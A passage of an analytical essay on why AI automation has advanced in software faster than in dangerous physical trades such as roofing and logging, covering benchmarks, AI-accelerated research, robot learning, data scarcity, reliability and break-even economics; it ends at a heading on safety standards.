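Matches are spread even more unevenly across skills. The Decoder notes that "Working with computers" has 6,840 matches, while guiding and motivating subordinates has none. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience": researchers favour fields where they can easily write down the task and verify the answer. Management has unclear goals, and its results may depend on a long chain of earlier decisions.

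Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the distribution of tasks and didn't ask researchers about their motives. People who build benchmarks usually know programming better than management, which would produce much the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that software can do work in other fields, so some of the coding benchmarks may be relevant beyond programming.

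The lack of an easy way to check results deters investors less than it deters researchers. Legal work accounts for 0.3% of the benchmark examples, but legal technology received 1.1% of private AI investment in 2025. Pre-training alone can produce a useful drafting tool, and a lawyer can check each draft before sending it. A roofer can only review a robot's work after it has nailed down the shingles.

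The use of AI agents is also concentrated in software. According to an Anthropic analysis cited by The Decoder, software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through Anthropic's public API, while every other industry accounted for a few per cent. This could be because AI developers trained agents mainly on code or because programmers were the most eager customers, and the two causes reinforce each other.

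Roofing shares some of management's problems. Even if a robot could climb and hammer as well as a person, developers would lack records of most of what an experienced roofer does, and some mistakes would show up only in the next storm.

### Coding models that speed up AI research

AI companies also concentrate on programming because they use the results themselves. A better coding model helps their staff write training software and run experiments for the next model, while a roofing robot gives its manufacturer no comparable benefit. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research and its coding model makes that research 10% more productive, the model is worth about $1 billion a year to the company before counting any sales.

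The best evidence of this effect comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

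The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

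Well-specified tasks are also the cheapest for developers to check and train on. If progress on them doubles, that doesn't imply that progress will double in management, let alone in roofing.

In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. A chief's remark about his own company is weaker evidence than METR's assessment, which drew on internal data.

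Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also have to choose questions and interpret results. If coding takes a share c of their time and becomes s times faster, and nothing else changes, the overall speed-up is

1 / [(1 − c) + c/s]

If coding takes half of research time and becomes ten times faster, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up coding alone can never make research more than twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR made a similar argument about bottlenecks in a personal analysis, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

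AI is not yet good at inventing new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent one as good as a method human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments.

Companies don't need proof of a large speed-up to invest in one. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A company that sees even a small chance of this has a strong reason to assign its next engineer to coding models, and so do its rivals. Wages and the number of customers, the main factors in the usual economic account of invention, have little effect on that decision.

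Faster AI research could eventually help roofers by producing better software for robots. But robotics researchers also have to build and test hardware, where AI may save them less time. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

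### OpenAI's changes of course on robots

A shortage of data led OpenAI to stop its robotics research in October 2020, a year after it presented the robotic hand that solved Rubik's Cubes. The decision became public in 2021, when Zaremba mentioned it in the podcast interview. The team had expected to go far with reinforcement learning on data its robots generated, but it had no equivalent of the text that language models learn from. Zaremba said other fields were "very, very rich with data".

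Zaremba also named technical obstacles in the Weights & Biases interview. Video might have supplied the missing records, but it takes far more computing than text. An uncompressed colour image of 300 by 300 pixels takes up 270,000 bytes, while a five-letter word takes up five. A model large enough to understand video would also have been hard to run fast enough to control a robot. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems to a field with several.

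Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued the work. But OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence, and working on language was a better use of its researchers for that goal. The company told VentureBeat that it was making faster progress with other methods, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback.

OpenAI set up a new robotics team in 2024 and announced a partnership with Figure, a start-up that makes humanoid robots. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure chose to develop its own AI (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). OpenAI is now developing its own humanoid and aims to demonstrate it in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the robot's "brain" is harder to create than its body (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*).

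In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team again, this time because of progress in general models. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build robot software on video models such as Sora. They then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. OpenAI moved the robotics researchers into its main research group and the hardware staff into its applied division. It said the change would speed up robotics. It was also under pressure to cut costs, with a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, so the reorganisation may have been partly meant to save money.

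A test by the chip company Nvidia gives the technical explanation some support. In simulated object-handling tasks, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised robot model, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). If such results carry over to real robots, some of the investment now counted as digital is also paying for physical skills. But the agent's response time and computing cost were still obstacles to using it in a machine that has to move continuously.

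GPT-6 did much worse on a jigsaw task that required precise contact and force control, succeeding only 10% of the time, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), a Chinese article about OpenAI's return to robotics. The article also reports that the company's robotics vacancies rose from 11 in May to 27 in September. Some were for running large sites where real robots would collect data around the clock, which suggests OpenAI did not expect general models to make up for the missing records on their own.

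## Why physical skill is harder for machines

Roboticists knew that physical work was hard for machines long before language models existed. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when ...". Roboticists now call this Moravec's paradox.

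### Moravec's paradox, then and now

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built that experience into large parts of the human brain. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Crossing a room feels easier than arithmetic because people are better at it and their brains do the work unconsciously.

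People are much worse than computers at long calculations. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, finishing in 1873, and only the first 527 were correct. In 1989, a new computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) thought the gap was temporary. He compared the best computer-controlled robots of the time to simple invertebrates, but he expected computing power to grow a thousandfold within a decade, which should make it possible to build robots that sense and move like reptiles.

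The claim about perception has held up least well. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who made the same observation as Moravec in the 1980s, acknowledges that computers have been good at labelling images since about 2012. The claim about mobility is partly outdated too, since robot dogs climb stairs and Waymo's taxis drive themselves through several American cities. Skilled work with the hands is still hard for machines. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil.

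The company also offers a different explanation of the paradox, which is that machines lack data on physical tasks. People write down what they can put into words, and nobody can put into words how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, so the web contains plenty of mathematics and almost no record of motor skill. On this view, physical tasks should get easier for machines once somebody collects the data.

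To test this, Physical Intelligence attempted household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed, such as using a key, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out. It trained its existing robot model further on each task, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A model trained on images and text, but with no earlier robot training, never succeeded after training on the same new data.

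That result supports the data explanation, but it doesn't refute Moravec. Children start life with abilities that evolution has shaped. Roofing is too recent a trade to be one of them, so apprentices have to learn to lay shingles, but they arrive with balance, grip and a fear of edges. A robot has to learn these before it can start on the trade.

### From camera images to motor commands

Most robot developers now use vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and instructions and output robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the term to Google's RT-2 model of July 2023. Google took a model that could already handle text and pictures and trained it on recordings of more than 130,000 attempts at tasks, made over 17 months by workers steering 13 robots by remote control.

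RT-2 produces movements the way a chatbot produces words. Given a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, it outputs a sequence of numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opens. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes another picture, and this repeats, often dozens of times for one task.

In one test, researchers asked the robot to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in the robot recordings. The model had learned what she looks like from the web and connected that to a movement it had learned from the recordings.

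Newer models plan further ahead. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe the model that Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026. It has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and it works as follows:

1. Up to four cameras supply the current image and a few earlier ones, taken a second apart. The robot also reports the positions of its joints.
2. A prompt gives the task ("peel vegetables") and the immediate step ("pick up the peeler"). It can include a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
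3. A network that Google originally trained on images and text processes all of this.
4. A smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them, in five rounds, into a sequence of 50 movement commands.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model computes the next sequence. A simple controller turns each command into motion at the joints.

Training adjusts the model to raise the average of

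log π(a | o, C)

where a is the sequence of movements in a recording, o is what the cameras and joints registered, C is the prompt, and π is the probability the model gives to those movements. This is next-word prediction with movements in place of words.

The prompt also includes labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so the model can learn from clumsy recordings without imitating them when it performs a task. When Ai and colleagues left these labels out, adding more recordings of mixed quality could make the robot worse at folding laundry.

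A robot gets the names of things and a good deal of common sense from language models. π0.7, for example, can respond correctly when asked for the object one would use to eat soup. But a robot has to learn how hard to press on a wet sponge from physical experience.

### Wet roofs, falling earth and bad hands

π0.7 shrinks every camera image to 448 by 448 pixels. If a camera takes in four metres of roof, each pixel covers about nine millimetres, which is wider than many cracks. Wet leaves and loose shingles make the picture harder to read, and a rotten board may lie underneath where no camera can see it. On a slope that is about to collapse, the only warning might be a thin crack behind a clump of grass. Sharper images would help with the crack, at the price of more computing. For the rotten board, a robot needs something other than a camera.

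A roofer finds a board by touch, pressing on it. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* gives touch as the main reason to doubt the present generation of humanoid robots. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed with anaesthetic, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

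She does eventually light the match, though, and many roofers work in gloves. π0.7 can slice a courgette using only images and joint positions, with no touch readings. Cameras can apparently replace a lot of touch when the contact is visible and the forces are small. In tree felling, the contact is hidden and the forces are large. As the cut closes, the saw begins to bind inside the trunk, and the faller feels it through the handles.

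Simulation could in principle give robots endless practice, and it works well for flying and walking. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that it works less well for handling objects, because friction depends on microscopic features of the surfaces and objects bend slightly where they touch. He notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

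On a roof, a small error in friction is enough. An object resting on a slope stays put if

μ ≥ tan θ

where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of the slope. For a roof that rises one metre over every two, tan θ is 0.5. If the simulator assumes a coefficient of 0.55, the robot stands safely. If rain has lowered the true figure to 0.45, it slides off. Developers can vary the friction during training so that the robot learns to be careful, but they still have to guess the range. With loose earth, the guess is harder, because its strength depends on water and buried layers that nobody has measured.

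Hardware also limits what robots can do. The dominant robot hand since the 1960s has been two parallel fingers that open and close. Brooks writes that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Forests and demolition sites are usually wetter and dirtier than factories, so grit can get into a hand's joints, and in a forest a falling branch may hit it.

Power is also a problem for machines that have to carry their own supply. A robot that runs a three-kilowatt chainsaw for two hours a day needs six kilowatt-hours for the saw alone, or about 30 kilograms of batteries at 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. An engine that converts a quarter of its fuel's energy into work would need about two kilograms of petrol. A heavy diesel vehicle can carry plenty of fuel, but it can't climb onto a roof.

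Robots can also react too slowly to sudden events. π0.7 sends most robots 50 commands a second, so a batch of 25 takes half a second. Ai and colleagues also train it to cope with computing delays of up to 240 milliseconds. In the worst case, when something happens just after the model receives its latest images, the robot responds 0.74 seconds later. A lump of earth falling from the top of a two-metre trench reaches the bottom sooner, in 0.64 seconds. Engineers can add a faster reflex, such as a circuit that stops the arm when it hits something, but only for events they have foreseen.

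Some of the largest models run on remote computers rather than on the robot. RT-2 ran in a Google data centre and sent its commands over a network. Physical Intelligence also runs its models in the cloud for the service described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which lets other companies adapt them to their own machines. This works in a warehouse, but a logging crew may be an hour's drive from the nearest phone signal.

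### What robots could do in 2026

Reported success rates for 2026 range from 10% to 99%, mainly because the tests are so different. The table's figures for π0.7 come from Ai and colleagues, and those for the start-up Generalist AI come from a Chinese article, 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. The other two rows, on the RoboDojo benchmarks, come from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, and from 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

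| System | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 (Generalist AI) | Several simple tasks | 99% on average |
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | Tasks in its training data | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | New tasks, or known tasks on a new robot | 60–80% |
| WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview (Manifold AI) | RoboDojo, simulated robots | 36% |
| Best language model | RoboDojo, hardest tasks on real robots | About 10% |

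Ai and colleagues tested the π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had never seen. They gave it sequences of three to six instructions, and it followed most of them. They also had it fold T-shirts with a large pair of robot arms for which they had collected no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who controlled the arms remotely and were also new to folding shirts with them.

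The robot still needed help with longer jobs. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only that request, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The researchers could then use those spoken instructions to train a second model to do the prompting. They acknowledge that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because a collection that size may contain something similar under another name.

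Generalist AI has improved quickly on easy tasks. GEN-1 has a 99% success rate, compared with 64% for the company's previous model. GEN-1's successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after watching a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Researchers taught it to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot used that to sweep. Generalist AI writes in *GEN-1* that the model "does not solve all tasks". The company also acknowledged that some tasks need a success rate above 99% before a robot is useful in real settings, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

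Figure, a humanoid robot maker, plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. One month in, it reported a sixfold rise in its robots' success at chores, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*. A sixfold rise can still leave the success rate low, as a rise from 2% to 12% would.

In November 2026, general language models, which control robots by writing code, held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every model designed for robots. The leading model's odds of beating a fixed reference model from 2024 had doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. There was no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August, but the leading model's odds on them then rose 21-fold in three months.

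This is hard to reconcile with Physical Intelligence's finding that a model without robot training never succeeded. Playground suggests that the laboratories may have begun training their general models specifically for robots. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rates far higher than its coding ability predicts, whereas Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon, which also codes well, rates about as expected. If so, physical data still matter and the leading laboratories have started using them, but Playground's public results can't settle the question.

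These models are also slow and expensive. On the hardest real-robot tasks, each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Only one attempt in ten succeeds, so a single attempt must take about three minutes and cost about $12, and most of the time and money goes to failed attempts. Playground projects that the best system will finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, or about a quarter of them at the slower two-year pace. The fast projection rests on three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for much of the rise. I would not rely on it, but it would be just as rash to assume that the success rate will stay at 10%.

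### The dispute over data

Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap" compares the data used to train large vision-language models with the data available to train robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view a large vision-language model's training data. Robots need video paired with movement commands, and as of August 2025 the largest reported collection held about one year of it. Developers had gathered that collection in under a year, so at that rate, matching the vision-language data would take roughly 100,000 years.

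That rate is already out of date. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and includes the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By April 2026 the company had half a million hours, or 57 years. Reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,750 times as much data, or roughly 11 doublings. Generalist's collection nearly doubled in the five months between those two totals, and at that pace it would reach 100,000 years in five or six years.

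The hours may not be equivalent, however. Much of Generalist's data seems to show people handling objects, while Goldberg counts only recordings that include a robot's own commands. Robots also don't necessarily need as much data as language models do. They already use much of what those models have learned, and Physical Intelligence needed only hours of new data per task. Generalist's best evidence that more data helps is that its models' errors in predicting the next movement fall in a regular pattern as the data grow. Lower prediction error should make a robot better at its job, but the company would have to measure task success separately to know how much better.

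Video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video, but he thinks recovering precise 3D finger movements from a flat picture is extremely difficult. Even so, adding video of people roughly doubled the performance of Physical Intelligence's robots in certain situations that only the human recordings covered, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*.

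Brooks objects that even perfect video does not record touch. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit them. Nobody has done the same for touch. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Later results count against the strongest version of his argument. Brooks cited Holson's challenges as examples of what humanoids can't do, and within months Physical Intelligence's robots, which are not humanoids, had managed several of them with simple grippers. They couldn't attempt one that he had singled out, hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, but the obstacle was a gripper too wide for the sleeve, not a lack of data.

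Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually prevail over conventional engineering, but disagrees about when. Until then, he wants companies to combine the two so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can collect data while doing commercial work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Most people in this dispute have a company to promote, including Brooks, whose firm makes wheeled warehouse robots.

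Goldberg's plan is persuasive for parcel handling and taxis. It helps less with roofing, because the data come from work that robots can already do profitably.

### Why 99% is not enough

If a robot completes each step of a job with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. A robot with a 99% success rate per step has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finishing a 50-step job.

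| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

To finish 50 steps 99% of the time, the robot can fail at only about one step in 5,000.

The formula underestimates a robot's chance of success if the robot can correct its mistakes, for example by picking up a dropped towel and starting again. A robot that fails at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those failures effectively succeeds at 99.9% of steps, which raises its chance of completing 50 steps from 60% to 95%. The formula also requires failures to be independent, and on a wet roof they aren't, since the same rain affects every step.

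Mistakes are harder to recover from when the work is dangerous. A tree that falls the wrong way can't be stood back up, and a hammer that slides off a roof may hit someone below. These mistakes can also be far more expensive. If a robot makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 attempts, and each mistake ruins a $20 parcel, the damage adds an average of two cents to the cost of each attempt. If each mistake instead drops a tree on a house and does $100,000 of damage, it adds an average of $100 per tree.

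Many working robots also depend on people to help when they fail. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. A roofing robot that needed the same help would put a worker back on the roof, possibly next to a heavy machine that had just slipped. Remote help, which Waymo uses for its taxis, avoids this if the robot can wait safely until somebody connects.

Danger also makes training data harder to collect, mainly because dangerous moments are rare. If 1% of American loggers, about 460 people, wore cameras for a full working year, they would record about 920,000 hours, almost twice Generalist's collection. At the 2024 death rate, an average of 0.5 fatal accidents would occur in those hours. Most of the recordings would show ordinary sawing, with very few moments when a faller has to run for safety.

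Developers can't easily stage those moments either. A kitchen robot can drop the same cup a thousand times, and π0.7 learns partly from such failures. A robot can't repeat a slope collapse that way, because the collapse might bury it and the next slope has different soil. Machines that people already drive on dangerous sites could help by recording the view together with the driver's control movements, a pairing Goldberg says robots lack. Those recordings would only cover work that a crew can do from a cab or by remote control.

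## What it costs to put software and robots to work

A robot that can do a job reliably still has to save its owner money. A manufacturer can spread its research costs over many customers, but each employer pays for installation, supervision, and any mistakes the robot makes.

### The break-even condition

Installing a machine pays if the wages and injury costs it saves in a year exceed the yearly cost of buying, installing, maintaining and supervising it, plus the cost of its failures. In symbols, the condition is

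H(w + d) > aK + M + H(r + s + f)

where H is the number of hours of human work the machine replaces in a year. For each of those hours, w is the cost of wages and benefits, d is what injuries cost the employer, r is the machine's running cost, s is supervision and f is the cost of failures. K is the price of purchase and installation, and M is yearly maintenance. The factor a turns K into equal yearly payments. At 5% interest over five years it is about 0.231, so a $100,000 machine costs $23,100 a year.

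Rearranging gives the number of hours at which the machine breaks even:

H = (aK + M) / (w + d − r − s − f)

If the bottom line is zero or negative, the machine loses money no matter how much the employer uses it. The two cases below leave out taxes, which also affect the comparison.

### An AI agent in an office

Suppose a clerk who costs $40 an hour spends an hour updating customer records from a batch of e-mails. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. According to a user's account in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, the model cost $100 for two days of work, or about $6 an hour. At that rate, a 40-minute attempt costs about $4, compared with $40 for the clerk's hour.

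If the benchmark score carries over to the office, the clerk has to redo 27.4% of the tasks, which adds an average of $11 per task. The remaining figures are assumptions. Checking each result takes nine minutes ($6). The clerk misses an error in 2% of the tasks, and each missed error later costs $200 to fix, an average of $4 per task. The total is $25 per task, a saving of $15. Connecting the agent to the company's systems costs $20,000, and the connection lasts three years. With $5,000 a year for upkeep, this comes to about $12,300 a year. The agent breaks even at about 820 hours of work a year, less than half of one clerk's working year.

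People's time and missed errors account for $21 of the $25, so whether the agent saves money depends mainly on its reliability. At these costs, it has to succeed in more than 35% of tasks to save anything. Success rates on harder professional work can be lower. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark covering 55 non-physical professions, the best model tested was GPT-5.5, which passed 24% of tasks, according to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*. At that rate, the office in this example would lose $4.40 per task. Newer models are better, but none of the six that the research group Epoch AI tried on its own work in November 2026, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

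Checking can also take much longer than nine minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design task in which GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted bad work. In the clerk's case, the saving disappears once checking takes more than about half an hour.

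### A robot on a changing roof

Now suppose a contractor buys a robot that nails shingles as fast as one roofer. The average industrial robot costs about $20,000, but it is an arm built for a factory floor. A weatherproof machine that can move around a roof might cost $150,000, plus $50,000 to adapt it and train the crew. Spread over five years, that is $46,200 a year, and maintenance and insurance add $20,000 a year.

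Average construction pay, with benefits, is about $45 an hour. With $5 added for injury costs, the robot saves $50 for each hour of work it replaces. But the crew has to transport it, lift it onto the roof and set it up, which takes four hours of labour for every 16 hours of nailing, or $12.50 per hour of nailing. Having a worker attend to it a quarter of the time adds another $12.50, and failures add $5. All these figures except pay are assumptions.

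The robot therefore saves $20 an hour and breaks even at about 3,310 hours a year. Because of rain, frost and short winter days, a roofing crew might use it for only 1,500 hours. The table compares the roofing robot with the office agent and with the same robot in a factory that makes roof panels. The factory has no moving costs and needs one attendant for many robots, so its hourly costs are $10, against $45 in savings.

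| Hours of human work replaced per year | Office agent | Robot on changing roofs | Same robot in a panel factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −$4,800 | −$56,200 | −$48,700 |
| 1,500 | +$10,200 | −$36,200 | −$13,700 |
| 4,000 | +$47,700 | +$13,800 | +$73,800 |
| Break-even point | 820 hours | 3,310 hours | 1,890 hours |

A factory can run a robot for 4,000 hours a year by working two shifts, but a roofing crew can't, and that limit matters more than the robot's price. Even a free robot would have to work about 1,580 hours to cover installation and upkeep, more than the 1,500 it would get. Greater speed would help more than a lower price, since a robot that worked twice as fast as a roofer would earn about $12,600 a year in those 1,500 hours, provided the contractor had twice as many roofs for it.

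Injury costs would have to be very high to change the result on their own. For the slower robot to break even at 1,500 hours, the employer's injury costs would have to be about $29 per hour of roofing, or $44,000 a year. The full premium for a roofer's risk of death, at the official US value, is under $7,000.

### Cameras and the 23% estimate

The best-known attempt to apply this kind of calculation to the whole economy is by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They studied computer vision, which covers tasks such as spotting defects on an assembly line or reading a medical scan. Their method had four steps:

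1. From the government's task database, they picked out 420 tasks that a vision system might do.
2. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a worker has to be and what it would cost to collect more examples.
3. They estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to that accuracy and running it for five years.
4. They compared that cost with what firms of different sizes pay their workers for the task.

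Engineering alone cost $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year after that. The researchers give the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. Counting only engineering costs and wages, a bakery would need roughly 220 bakers to recover the cost of the system.

Svanberg and colleagues found that of the wages firms paid for vision tasks, only 23% went to tasks they could profitably automate. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay in American non-farm businesses, so the tasks worth automating accounted for about 0.4%. Even a $1,000 system would have cost too much for some tasks in small firms and in low-paid jobs made up of many different tasks, and many dangerous jobs are of this kind.

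If a single system did each task for the entire country, the tasks worth automating would account for 88% of the wages. The researchers doubted that this would happen soon, because a seller has to win over many separate firms, which may refuse to share their data.

The 23% figure is sensitive to the cost assumptions. The engineering costs came from one case study, and about 40% of the tasks needed higher accuracy than any system in the underlying cost data had reached. If data and computing were free and the engineering team were small, the share would rise to 49%.

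*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, models firms that can automate part of a task. The paper estimates that when each firm needs its own system, 10.8% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating and over 99.99% of firms would adopt nothing. Most of that 10.8% is partial automation, because the last few points of accuracy are so expensive that it is often cheaper to leave the difficult cases to a person. When all the firms in an industry group share a system, the share of pay worth automating rises to 96.7%. The two studies use different models, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% doesn't show that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026.

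### What has changed since 2024

AI has become much cheaper. In Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

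The rate also varies between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and by a factor of 3.2 a year on another.

Employers' bills have fallen less, partly because they now give AI longer jobs. Coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) as ordinary coding questions and chat, according to a Stanford study described in Quartz (2026). *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in token prices than Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, even after adjusting for quality, and no clear fall in the price of a completed task. The newest models can also cost more. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and costs about 75% more per task at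 maximum effort, according to MindStudio, a software vendor.

Longer tasks can also cost more per hour of work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work replaced on 45-minute programming tasks, but $120 on two-hour tasks, as much as a human engineer. The dollar figures, from December 2025, are out of date, but the pattern may still hold because a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

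For the office clerk, a 13-fold fall in computing prices would cut the cost of an attempt from $4 to 31 cents. The total cost per task would fall only from $25 to about $21.30, a smaller saving than better models would bring, because the clerk would still have to check the results and redo the failures.

Cheaper AI has probably done more to lower the cost of automating the vision tasks. Many employers can now send a photograph to a general model instead of paying for a custom system, which removes much of the data and engineering cost. The 49% estimate is therefore likely closer to the current share than the 23% estimate, and the true share could be higher. But the bakery still needs a camera and a worker to throw away the spoiled flour.

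Robot prices have fallen by only about 5% a year. A 5% drop in the roofing robot's price would save the contractor about $1,700 a year and lower the break-even point by fewer than 90 hours. Cheaper AI could still greatly reduce the cost of running robots that use general language models. In Playground's hardest robot tests, a three-minute attempt cost about $12 in computing, or $240 an hour, nearly five times the roofer's hourly cost. At Epoch AI's rate of decline, the hourly computing cost would fall to about $18 after one year. The contractor would still have to pay for the machine, moving it and the attendant.

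### Small crews and temporary sites

Software is easy to scale because the seller can copy it, so one program can serve a thousand accounting firms at the same time. A robot can only be in one place at a time. A rental company can share one among several roofers, but it needs a truck and a crew for each move, and the roofers all want the robot in the same dry months.

Dangerous jobs also consist of many tasks, so a machine that does only one of them may not have enough work. In a roofing crew of five who each work 1,500 hours a year, nailing shingles might take 30% of the time. Even if a robot could do all the nailing, it would have only 2,250 hours of work a year, about a thousand fewer than it needs. The roofers would still be on the roof for the other 70% of the work, so most of the danger would remain.

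Variety also makes each installation more expensive. An engineer may set up a factory robot once in several years, but a robot on a building site needs adjusting more often because the slope, the access and the position of other workers change with each job, and sometimes during the day. A contractor can reduce this work by specialising in similar houses, but then has fewer customers.

These difficulties also affect sellers. ION Analytics reports that investors worry about long deployment cycles, difficult integration and costly failures. It lists several robotics ventures that closed because of high development costs and failed attempts to sell their products, including Alphabet's Everyday Robots in 2023, K-Scale Labs in 2025 and Cartwheel Robotics in 2026.

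### Safety standards and liability

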